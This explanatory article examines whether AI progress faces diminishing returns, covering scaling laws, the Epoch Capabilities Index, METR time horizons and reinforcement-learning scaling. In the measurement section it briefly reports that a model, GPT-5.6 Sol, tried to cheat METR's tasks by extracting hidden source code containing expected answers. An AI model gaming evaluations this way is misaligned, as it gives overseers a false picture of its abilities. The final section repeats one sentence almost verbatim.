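# Diminishing returns to scale, capital and researcher headcount as drivers of AI progress

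## Returns, inputs and how progress is measured

AI developers improve their models mainly by training them with more computing power, or compute, and by finding better methods and data, which get more capability from the same compute. Both take money for chips and researchers. Compute is measured in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Each further gain tends to take a multiple of the previous input, so people ask how long progress can keep its pace.

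There are two possible explanations for any slowdown in AI progress, past or expected. One is that returns are shrinking, so each extra chip or researcher adds less than the last. The other is that the field cannot keep adding money and talent at the present rate. Progress is the product of how much input is added and how much each unit contributes, so neither explanation is sufficient on its own.

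Economists call the strength of the link between an input and an output an elasticity. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it as the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, with the other inputs held fixed. For small changes it follows that

growth of output = elasticity × growth of input

and where several inputs grow at once, their contributions add up. An elasticity of 0.5 with an input that grows 2% a year gives about 1% growth. So does an elasticity of 0.1 with an input that grows 10% a year.

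A made-up index shows how steady progress and diminishing returns can occur together. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds ten points while methods stay fixed. A developer starts with one unit of compute and a score of 100, then multiplies its compute by ten each year. Its score rises to 110, 120 and then 130. The first ten-point gain requires 9 extra units of compute, the second 90 and the third 900. The return on each extra unit falls a hundredfold, while the yearly gain stays at ten points.

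If the budget stops growing, the developer trains every new model with the same 1,000 units and the score stays at 130. If the developer instead keeps adding 900 units each year, its largest addition so far, the yearly gains drop to 2.8 points, then 1.7, then 1.2. In both cases, a tenfold increase in the budget would still add ten points.

### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

The flattening in this example is the mildest thing that "diminishing returns" can mean. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute, and the flattening is part of the formula. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use the same shape for capability. Among models with the same training recipe they set

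C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the methods. Equal steps in C need equal multiples of F. This kind of diminishing is compatible with any speed of progress, provided compute grows fast enough.

A stronger claim is that results fall short of the law, so that a tenfold increase in compute that used to add ten points now adds six. On a chart with compute on a logarithmic axis, the straight line would bend, and progress would slow even if spending kept growing at the same rate. Such a bend is hard to detect from outside because larger models usually come with newer methods and data. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k for only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The newest family had the lowest value, 0.12, compared with 0.18 and 0.20 for the other two. They could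 not explain the low figure and trusted it less than the others, so it is weak evidence of a bend.

The phrase can also mean that research ideas become harder to find. Here Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute that a given capability requires, and R for research effort, which combines researchers, AI research labour and the compute for experiments. Then

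improvement in A per year = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures how much a larger research effort increases discoveries at a given moment, and β measures how fast the search gets harder. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, R^λ / A^β. If β is above zero, this rate falls as A rises, unless R rises too. It stays constant only when λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. The growth rate of A divided by that of R is then λ/β, the returns to research.

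If λ and β both equal 1, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. If effort is frozen, efficiency still rises by the same amount each year, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, so the first doubling takes one year, the second two and the third four. Freezing research effort therefore slows algorithmic progress gradually, while freezing training compute, with methods fixed, ends the gains at once. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work showing that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors required ever more research effort.

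### From money to capability

AI developers use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into the runs that produce a released model. Experimental compute goes into research runs whose models are never released. Inference compute runs finished models, for customers or for the developer's own research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experimental compute made up 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.

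Money pays for chips and researchers. Chips and researchers together produce algorithms, and chips and algorithms together produce capability. Cunningham and colleagues show that the elasticities along such a chain multiply, so a low elasticity at one step reduces the effect of every input before it. If 1% more research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 0.5%, and 1% more efficiency raises some output by 0.4%, then 1% more effort raises that output by 0.2%. Money raises capability through both training runs and research, and the two contributions add.

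Effective compute combines training compute and algorithms in a single measure. Anson Ho, writing in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains it using a graph of capability against training compute. A better method shifts the line on this graph to the left, so that the same capability takes less compute. If a developer needs only a third of the FLOP it needed before, its effective compute triples with the same chips. Algorithmic progress is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. The name is a little misleading, since Ho thinks better data may account for most of this progress.

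With steady growth, and with growth counted in doublings per year, the pieces combine:

growth of effective compute = growth of training compute + returns to research × growth of research effort

If training compute and research effort both double every year and the returns to research are 1, effective compute quadruples every year. Cunningham and colleagues calculate growth in research effort as the average growth of its inputs, weighted by what developers spend on each. If developers spend equally on researchers and experimental compute, 20% growth in researchers and 60% growth in experimental compute produce 40% growth in research effort.

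The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, who estimate that better methods would have produced about 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed. By that central estimate, more than half of the progress would continue at first if training compute were frozen. Freezing all compute would slow progress more, because experiments also need chips. But Ho and colleagues' range for the contribution of methods is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so compute could be either the main driver or a minor one.

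The sum also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. When savings grow with scale, part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from building larger models, so the two terms of the sum can't be fully separated.

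### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Capability itself has no natural unit. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions or tasks, but any one benchmark is informative for only a short time. Early models all score near the bottom and later ones all score near the top. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale. In the method that Ho and colleagues devised for it, every model has a capability C, every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

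score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fit works because different models have taken overlapping sets of tests, much as one can rank chess players who never met through the opponents they share. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks. Neither release dates nor compute enter the calculation, so it does not presuppose any trend over time.

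The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, but this does not mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A percentage elasticity therefore makes no sense on this scale, and the return to compute has to be measured in points per multiple of compute, as in the made-up index above.

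A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their overall capability implied, and lower on one that uses images. Developers can also tune models to well-known tests, which raises the models' scores more than their usefulness.

### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, expresses capability in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software. The easiest take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Among the longer ones is an eight-hour job of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length, t. Where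 no such times existed, researchers estimated the length. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

The fitted value h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; models usually finish them much faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved around a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed another third. One of the original authors adds in a 2026 note for METR that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take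 over, and that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

### Why the choice of scale matters

Ho and colleagues found that their capability score tracks the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 15 points a year means three doublings, or an eightfold increase in the horizon each year. The table shows a hypothetical series of models improving at this pace, along with their scores on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2 per point.

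| Year | ECI | Time horizon | Score on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 10 minutes | 2% |
| 1 | 145 | 80 minutes | 27% |
| 2 | 160 | 10.7 hours | 88% |
| 3 | 175 | 85 hours | 99% |

The ECI column rises linearly and the horizon column exponentially. The benchmark score rises by 25 percentage points, then 61, then 11, which on its own suggests that progress slowed in the third year, but the horizon gains more hours that year than in either of the previous two.

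Statistics alone cannot determine the right scale. METR's formula treats equal multiples of human time as equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by allowing the relation between human time and difficulty to curve. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that there may be more ranges where difficulty rises unusually slowly or quickly among tasks longer than those in the current suite.

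Measured progress also depends on which tasks are counted. METR updated its measure in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continued exponential gains on some capabilities and weaker results where success takes judgement. For example, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the 80% horizon on real research work grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies.

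The measured pace of progress can also depend on which models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic, which found that capability on Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That figure includes unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace.

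Measurement is weakest for the newest models, where a change of pace would first appear. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the task suite it used until the November update. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The ECI is also prone to false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the pace of progress, their method usually detected it within two to three months. However, the method also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none.

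## What more training compute buys

Most of a language model's training, a stage called pretraining, consists of guessing the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Developers score these guesses with the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p for each token, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An average loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of 5% for the right token, and a loss of 2 to about 14%. The best-known scaling laws describe how this average falls as training grows.

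### The 2020 power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers of very different sizes, mostly at OpenAI. The smallest had 768 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the largest had 1.5 billion. The training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Three formulas fitted the results:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

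L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and C the training compute. The constants N_c, D_c and C_c depend on the text and on how it is split into tokens. Each formula holds only while the other inputs are plentiful, and the one for compute also assumes the developer divides compute well between a larger model and more text. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrow layers.

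The compute exponent of 0.050 is the elasticity that matters most for this subject. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67 after one tenfold increase and to 2.38 after a second. Doubling compute cuts the loss by only 3.4%, and halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most new compute on model size. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model about 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as many tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes an apparent contradiction, since the exponent for data is higher than for parameters. But in these experiments, larger models needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss, which reduced the need for extra text.

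The scaling laws cannot all hold indefinitely. *The scaling inconsistency*, an online essay, describes L(D) as the best loss that any amount of compute can reach with D tokens. If data grows with compute C only as C^0.27, as Kaplan and colleagues recommended, that limit falls as C^−0.026, while the compute law has the loss falling faster, as C^−0.050. At some scale, the compute law predicts a loss below that limit. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in the range they tested, but wrote that the loss must flatten before it reaches zero.

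### Chinchilla and the irreducible term

Two years later, a group at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and arrived at

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from limited training data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. The first term, 1.69, is the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues interpret as the entropy of natural text. Many sentences have more than one reasonable continuation, so even a perfect predictor can't know which one the writer chose. At a loss of 1.69, such a predictor would typically give the right token a probability of about 18%.

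Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so on a fixed compute budget, a larger model must train on less data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for roughly three times the parameters and three times the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that size should grow faster than data. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made during training. Developers lower it gradually, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to.

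To test the result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text instead of 300 billion. Their formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher (1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251) and 1.94 for Chinchilla (1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163). Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, though it also used a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters.

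If a developer always picks the best mix, the formula reduces to a constant plus a power of compute:

L = E + k × C^(−αβ/(α+β))

E is the irreducible loss, k is a constant, and α and β are the exponents for parameters and data. The fitted values give a compute exponent of about 0.154, which applies only to the loss above E. The table follows this path upwards from 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about the budget of Gopher and Chinchilla. The last column applies the 2020 exponent to the same increases.

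| Compute | Best number of tokens | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Loss under the 2020 law, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3 trillion | 0.239 | 1.93 | 100% |
| 10× | 11 trillion | 0.168 | 1.86 | 89% |
| 100× | 38 trillion | 0.118 | 1.81 | 79% |
| 1,000× | 135 trillion | 0.083 | 1.77 | 71% |
| 1,000,000× | 6,000 trillion | 0.029 | 1.72 | 50% |

A millionfold increase in training compute would halve the loss under the 2020 law, to about 0.96, but under the later formula the loss can't fall below 1.69. The two laws can look alike over a few tenfold increases, but they diverge at larger scales, for which nobody has data.

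The later law is also uncertain. Nobody can observe its floor directly, so the value is extrapolated from the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best mix of parameters and tokens in three ways, and the estimates diverge as models grow. For a model with a trillion parameters, one method gives 26.5 trillion tokens and another 94.1 trillion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows why such forecasts are sensitive to the law's two exponents, α and β. The best number of tokens per parameter grows with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so it stays constant only if the exponents are equal. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, it rises by a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute.

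### Ord's paradox and Gwern's answer

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the returns to compute are much worse than they look on AI companies' charts. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he starts with an OpenAI chart that shows o1's accuracy on competition mathematics rising in a straight line with compute. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the amount of compute. In computer science, a method that needs exponentially more resources for linear gains is usually close to brute force.

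He then points out that under the 2020 law, compute has to rise with the 20th power of accuracy, if accuracy means one divided by the loss. The corresponding powers are about 11 for data and 13 for parameters, while computer scientists rarely meet powers above 3 in problems they consider tractable. In Ord's view, better algorithms don't change this relationship. He cites an estimate that they cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, but developers would still need exponentially more compute for each gain, starting from a lower base.

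Some of this depends on Ord's measure of accuracy. Under the Chinchilla formula, loss can't fall below 1.69, so accuracy in his sense could never exceed 1/1.69. Halving only the loss above that floor takes about 90 times the compute, which is still steep but corresponds to a power of 6.5 instead of 20. Ord also points to a bend in Hoffmann and colleagues' chart of loss against compute as a sign of even worse scaling, but part of that bend comes from the floor, because any power law with a floor bends when total loss is plotted on logarithmic axes.

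Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, objects to how people usually use the phrase "diminishing returns". In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* he argues that returns to scale have always diminished, and that the phrase should mean results worse than the known power laws predict. If those laws predict that a tenfold increase in compute will cut the loss by 11%, a cut of only 5% would count. His earlier essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, uses the phrase in much the same way. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was more than ten times larger than any previous neural network, and it kept benefiting from the extra size, which surprised Branwen and many others.

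Ord and Branwen can both be right, because they agree on the curve. Ord calls the scaling laws smooth and long-lasting, and evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". He questions whether following them is worth the expense. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. He counts the enormous growth in data centres as a cost, even if building them so fast is impressive. He allows that the expense may still be worthwhile, since early believers in scaling saw that companies could afford budgets thousands of times larger and that the resulting systems might be worth far more. That depends on the practical value of a lower loss, which the loss itself doesn't measure.

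### From lower loss to harder tasks

A model's ability can improve a lot while its average loss falls only slightly. Most tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common phrase, and only a few require knowledge or reasoning. Suppose one token in a hundred is the answer to a hard question. If a model raises its probability for those answers from 1% to 50% and changes nothing else, users would notice the difference at once, but its average loss would fall by only 0.039, or 2% of a loss of 1.93.

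Long tasks magnify small improvements in another way. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 13% of such jobs. At 99% per step it finishes 37%, and at 99.5% it finishes 61%. Each halving of the error rate brings a large gain until the model succeeds on most jobs, after which the gains shrink.

By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, Chinchilla's loss was less than 3% below Gopher's, yet it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* cautions that even where researchers can extrapolate the loss, it is unclear how the model's behaviour will change. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on other kinds of text fell in step with loss on the training text, but this does not show how lower loss affects behaviour.

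Returns can look worse than they are when measured as test scores. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in *Scaling AI* how often AI-written programs would pass their tests as the computing budget grew. Going from $10 million to $100 million raised the pass rate from about 65% to 75%. A billion dollars would bring it to about 80%, and a trillion dollars to only 90%. That last thousandfold increase adds just ten points but halves the failure rate. On the logistic scale that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), each tenfold budget increase beyond $100 million brings about the same gain. Record pass rates had already exceeded these figures because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

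The ECI covers a broader range of tasks than loss does. Ho and colleagues assume that, for models with the same recipe, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If so, steady percentage cuts in loss correspond to steady gains in ECI points. They estimate that frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year, with about 0.25 of that coming from training compute. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that compute grew fourfold a year. Together, these estimates imply that a tenfold increase in compute would add about 0.4 units, or roughly nine months of progress at the frontier.

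Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has recently advanced by about 14 ECI points a year. If compute's share of progress has stayed the same, ten times the compute would add roughly ten points, which corresponds to about two doublings of the time horizon. The length of task a model can handle would therefore quadruple, while the loss would fall by 11% under the 2020 law. The elasticity of output with respect to compute is 0.05 if output is measured by the inverse of the loss, and about 0.6 if it is measured by the time horizon. So Ord's verdict of very poor returns holds for the loss but much less for the time horizon, although even the horizon grows proportionally more slowly than compute.

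The estimate is imprecise. Given Ho and colleagues' range for the contribution of methods, a tenfold increase in training compute could be worth between about 2 and 19 points.

### The reports about Orion

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the largest AI companies were getting less from scale than they had hoped (Booth, 2024, *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*). The Information reported that Orion, an OpenAI model later released as GPT-4.5, had failed to meet expectations in internal tests, and Reuters and Bloomberg described diminishing returns across leading companies. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of scaling, said that the field had "hit a wall". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "there is no wall", and a spokesperson for Anthropic said the company had seen no deviation from the scaling laws.

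These accounts, as Booth relays them, compare Orion with people's hopes, not its loss with the loss that a scaling law predicted. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Booth that people he spoke to at OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have expected a system that could write a PhD thesis. He also recalled that GPT-4 used about 100 times the compute of GPT-3 and came 33 months later. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, a successor with ten times GPT-4's compute would achieve only half of that jump, even if the scaling law held perfectly. Repeating the full jump would have required up to a million GPUs, the chips used for training, which was more than any known cluster had at the time.

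The most surprising person to say that gains from bigger models had plateaued was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and once among the strongest believers in scaling. He has since spoken of a return to an "age of research". His experience gives the claim some weight, but as Booth notes, his new company had less money and compute than its rivals and would benefit if scale mattered less. Anthropic and OpenAI had the opposite interest. His claim can also be true even if the scaling law still holds, because when the next tenfold increase in compute costs billions, a good idea may be a cheaper way to get the same gain.

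### Running short of text

A shortage of data would make models improve less than the compute law predicts, because the law assumes that training text grows along with the model. People have written a finite amount of text, and only part of it is available and good enough to use. Hoffmann and colleagues' collection of web pages, books, news and code held about 2.4 trillion tokens, by their figures, and training Chinchilla already meant going through its Wikipedia articles more than three times. In the table above, a thousandfold increase in compute requires 135 trillion tokens, over 50 times the size of that collection.

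The Chinchilla formula also shows the effect such a shortage would have. Suppose a developer has trained on the 38 trillion tokens in the 100× row and can't find any more. Training larger models would still shrink the term for limited size, but the term for limited data would stay the same. The table compares this developer's next three tenfold increases in compute with those of a developer that has all the text it needs.

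| Tenfold increase | Fall in loss with enough text | Fall in loss with text fixed at 38 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.035 | 0.029 |
| Second | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| Third | 0.017 | 0.006 |

The first step still brings nearly its full improvement, while the third brings about a third of what it would with enough text. No amount of compute would reduce this developer's loss below about 1.755. A data limit therefore reduces the returns to compute gradually, starting early, and a company could miss the start of the decline. The calculation counts each token once. Training on the same text again may help, but Hoffmann and colleagues claim their results only for training that doesn't repeat data.

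Commercial incentives make the shortage worse. A small model trained for longer costs less to run than a large one of equal quality, so a company with many customers has reason to use even more text per parameter than the formula recommends.

Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told Booth that high-quality data was especially scarce for reasoning and mathematics. He expected every tenfold increase in scale to require further innovations, but he didn't expect progress to slow overall. AI models have since improved rapidly in mathematics despite the scarcity of human text, which fits his view. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, they can now win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from larger pretraining runs.

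### The AI100 report

Scaling drove the chief advances in generative AI over the past five years but is running into limits of data and compute, according to the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), released in November 2026. Stanford University hosts the study, and an expert panel writes a report every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists this conclusion first. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the limits as a shortage of new, high-quality data and the excessive cost of compute for frontier models. The panel expects the next phase to rely more on cleverer algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

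The cost of compute limits how fast inputs can grow without changing the returns, while the data shortage reduces the gain from each unit of compute. The panel doesn't forecast a general slowdown. Smith lists as its last conclusion that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented, and that the next five should be just as surprising if that pace continues.

### The frontier since 2024

Frontier capability kept rising after the reports about Orion. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o1 scored about 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. The total rise was about 25 points in 21 months, close to the trend of 14 points a year. Marcus was wrong about AI progress as a whole when he said in late 2024 that the field seemed to be stuck.

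A narrower claim about pretraining could still be right. If the index is rising by 14 points a year, Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the contribution of better methods implies that it would still rise by nearly 8 points a year without any gain from extra training compute. The top of their range implies a rise of almost 13 points, which would be hard to distinguish from 14 with only a few years of data.

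The models behind the recent gains also differ in more than scale. OpenAI reportedly called o1 "GPT-4o with reasoning" internally, which suggests that its advantage came from training it to think for longer rather than from a larger base model. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4.5 even though Epoch AI estimates that it took less training compute. The best models can therefore keep improving whether returns to pretraining are good, poor or falling.

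To tell these cases apart, a developer would have to train several models with the same recipe and data at different scales, predict the loss of the largest from the smaller ones, and publish both the predicted and actual loss. An Anthropic spokesperson said in 2024 that the company saw no deviation, presumably based on comparisons of this kind, but outsiders cannot check that claim. The nearest public substitute is Ho and colleagues' comparison within the Llama families, which is too small to be conclusive.

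## What reinforcement learning and inference compute buy

Since late 2024, AI developers have had two more ways to turn compute into capability. They train a pretrained model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards successful attempts. They also let the finished model write a long chain of thought before it answers, which uses more inference compute. The resulting models are called reasoning models, and OpenAI's first was o1.

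### Learning from attempts

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure for mathematics. In each round, the model receives 48 problems and makes 16 attempts at each, with up to 12,288 tokens of thinking and 2,048 for the solution per attempt. A program checks each answer and might score it 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then subtracts the average score for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt scores 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. The updated model starts the next round with new problems.

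The model can learn to reason without being shown how. A habit such as checking a result becomes more common if attempts that include it succeed more often. But when all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

After training, the model answers a question one token at a time, and every token takes another pass through the model. Generating ten times as many tokens therefore takes roughly ten times the compute. The model can use the extra tokens to work out intermediate results, find an error or try another method. Users can also run several separate attempts and keep the best, provided they can recognise it.

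### Accuracy against compute

The OpenAI chart behind Ord's scaling paradox is one of a pair showing o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. One chart plots accuracy against reinforcement-learning compute and the other against inference compute, both with compute on a logarithmic axis. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the two slopes and adds a later chart, on another version of AIME, that covers the training of o1 and its successor o3.

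| Type of compute | Increase | Accuracy on AIME | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, o1 | 100× | about 20% to 80% | 30 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100× | about 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 to o3 | 10,000× | about 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

As with pretraining, each equal gain requires multiplying the input by the same factor. A tenfold increase in inference compute raised scores by about twice as many points as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. The reinforcement learning figure depends on the scale used. It is about 4,000 if o1's training trend is extended in a straight line, and about 10,000 on the logistic scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

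He found similar inference slopes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME and for several OpenAI models on a set of abstract puzzles, though he notes that accuracy sometimes levels off below 80%. He also notes that o3, which had roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, matches its performance with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3, but he infers GPT-5's extra training from this pattern, so the comparison can't confirm the pattern.

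### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line on these charts must eventually bend. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of new problems that a model solves:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and B is 1. It reaches 40% at C_mid. Ten times that compute raises its success rate to 56%, a gain of about 16 points, and another tenfold increase raises it to 59.6%, a gain of about 3.

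The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. For the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling depended on the recipe. Higher numerical precision in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Training with longer chains of thought slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to overtake an 8-billion-parameter model's final result, so a better base model can make reinforcement learning more productive.

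In April 2026 Meta reported that its model Muse Spark's success rate on its training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a line or an S-curve predicts better. They fitted both to the first 200 training steps of two versions of an open model, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The two fits were often almost identical up to step 200. After that, the version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the version also trained on code flattened out. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

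Part of the gain from reinforcement learning may come from making existing abilities more reliable. In mathematics, Cheng and colleagues often found that training raised success on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On one planning task that the base model rarely solved, single-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%. They show mathematically that even an improvement on both measures can occur without new reasoning strategies, because training can make a rare but useful strategy common. Gains of this kind depend on what the model can already do, even if rarely, after pretraining.

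### GPT-5's smaller training run

GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining compute to continue the roughly hundredfold growth between earlier GPT generations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Most language models had used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, the stage that follows it. With the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a model that costs $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could perform equally well. These are rough figures from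 limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks.

A simple model explains why moving the money made sense. Let P be spending on pretraining and R spending on reinforcement learning, and suppose

capability = a ln P + b ln R

Suppose performance rises as a ln P + b ln R, where P is spending on pretraining and R is spending on reinforcement learning. An extra dollar then adds about a/P if it goes to pretraining and b/R if it goes to reinforcement learning. If tripling either amount is equally useful, a equals b. When P is 100 times R, the extra dollar therefore adds 100 times as much to performance in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. This advantage shrinks as R grows and disappears when R/P equals b/a, which here means equal spending on both.

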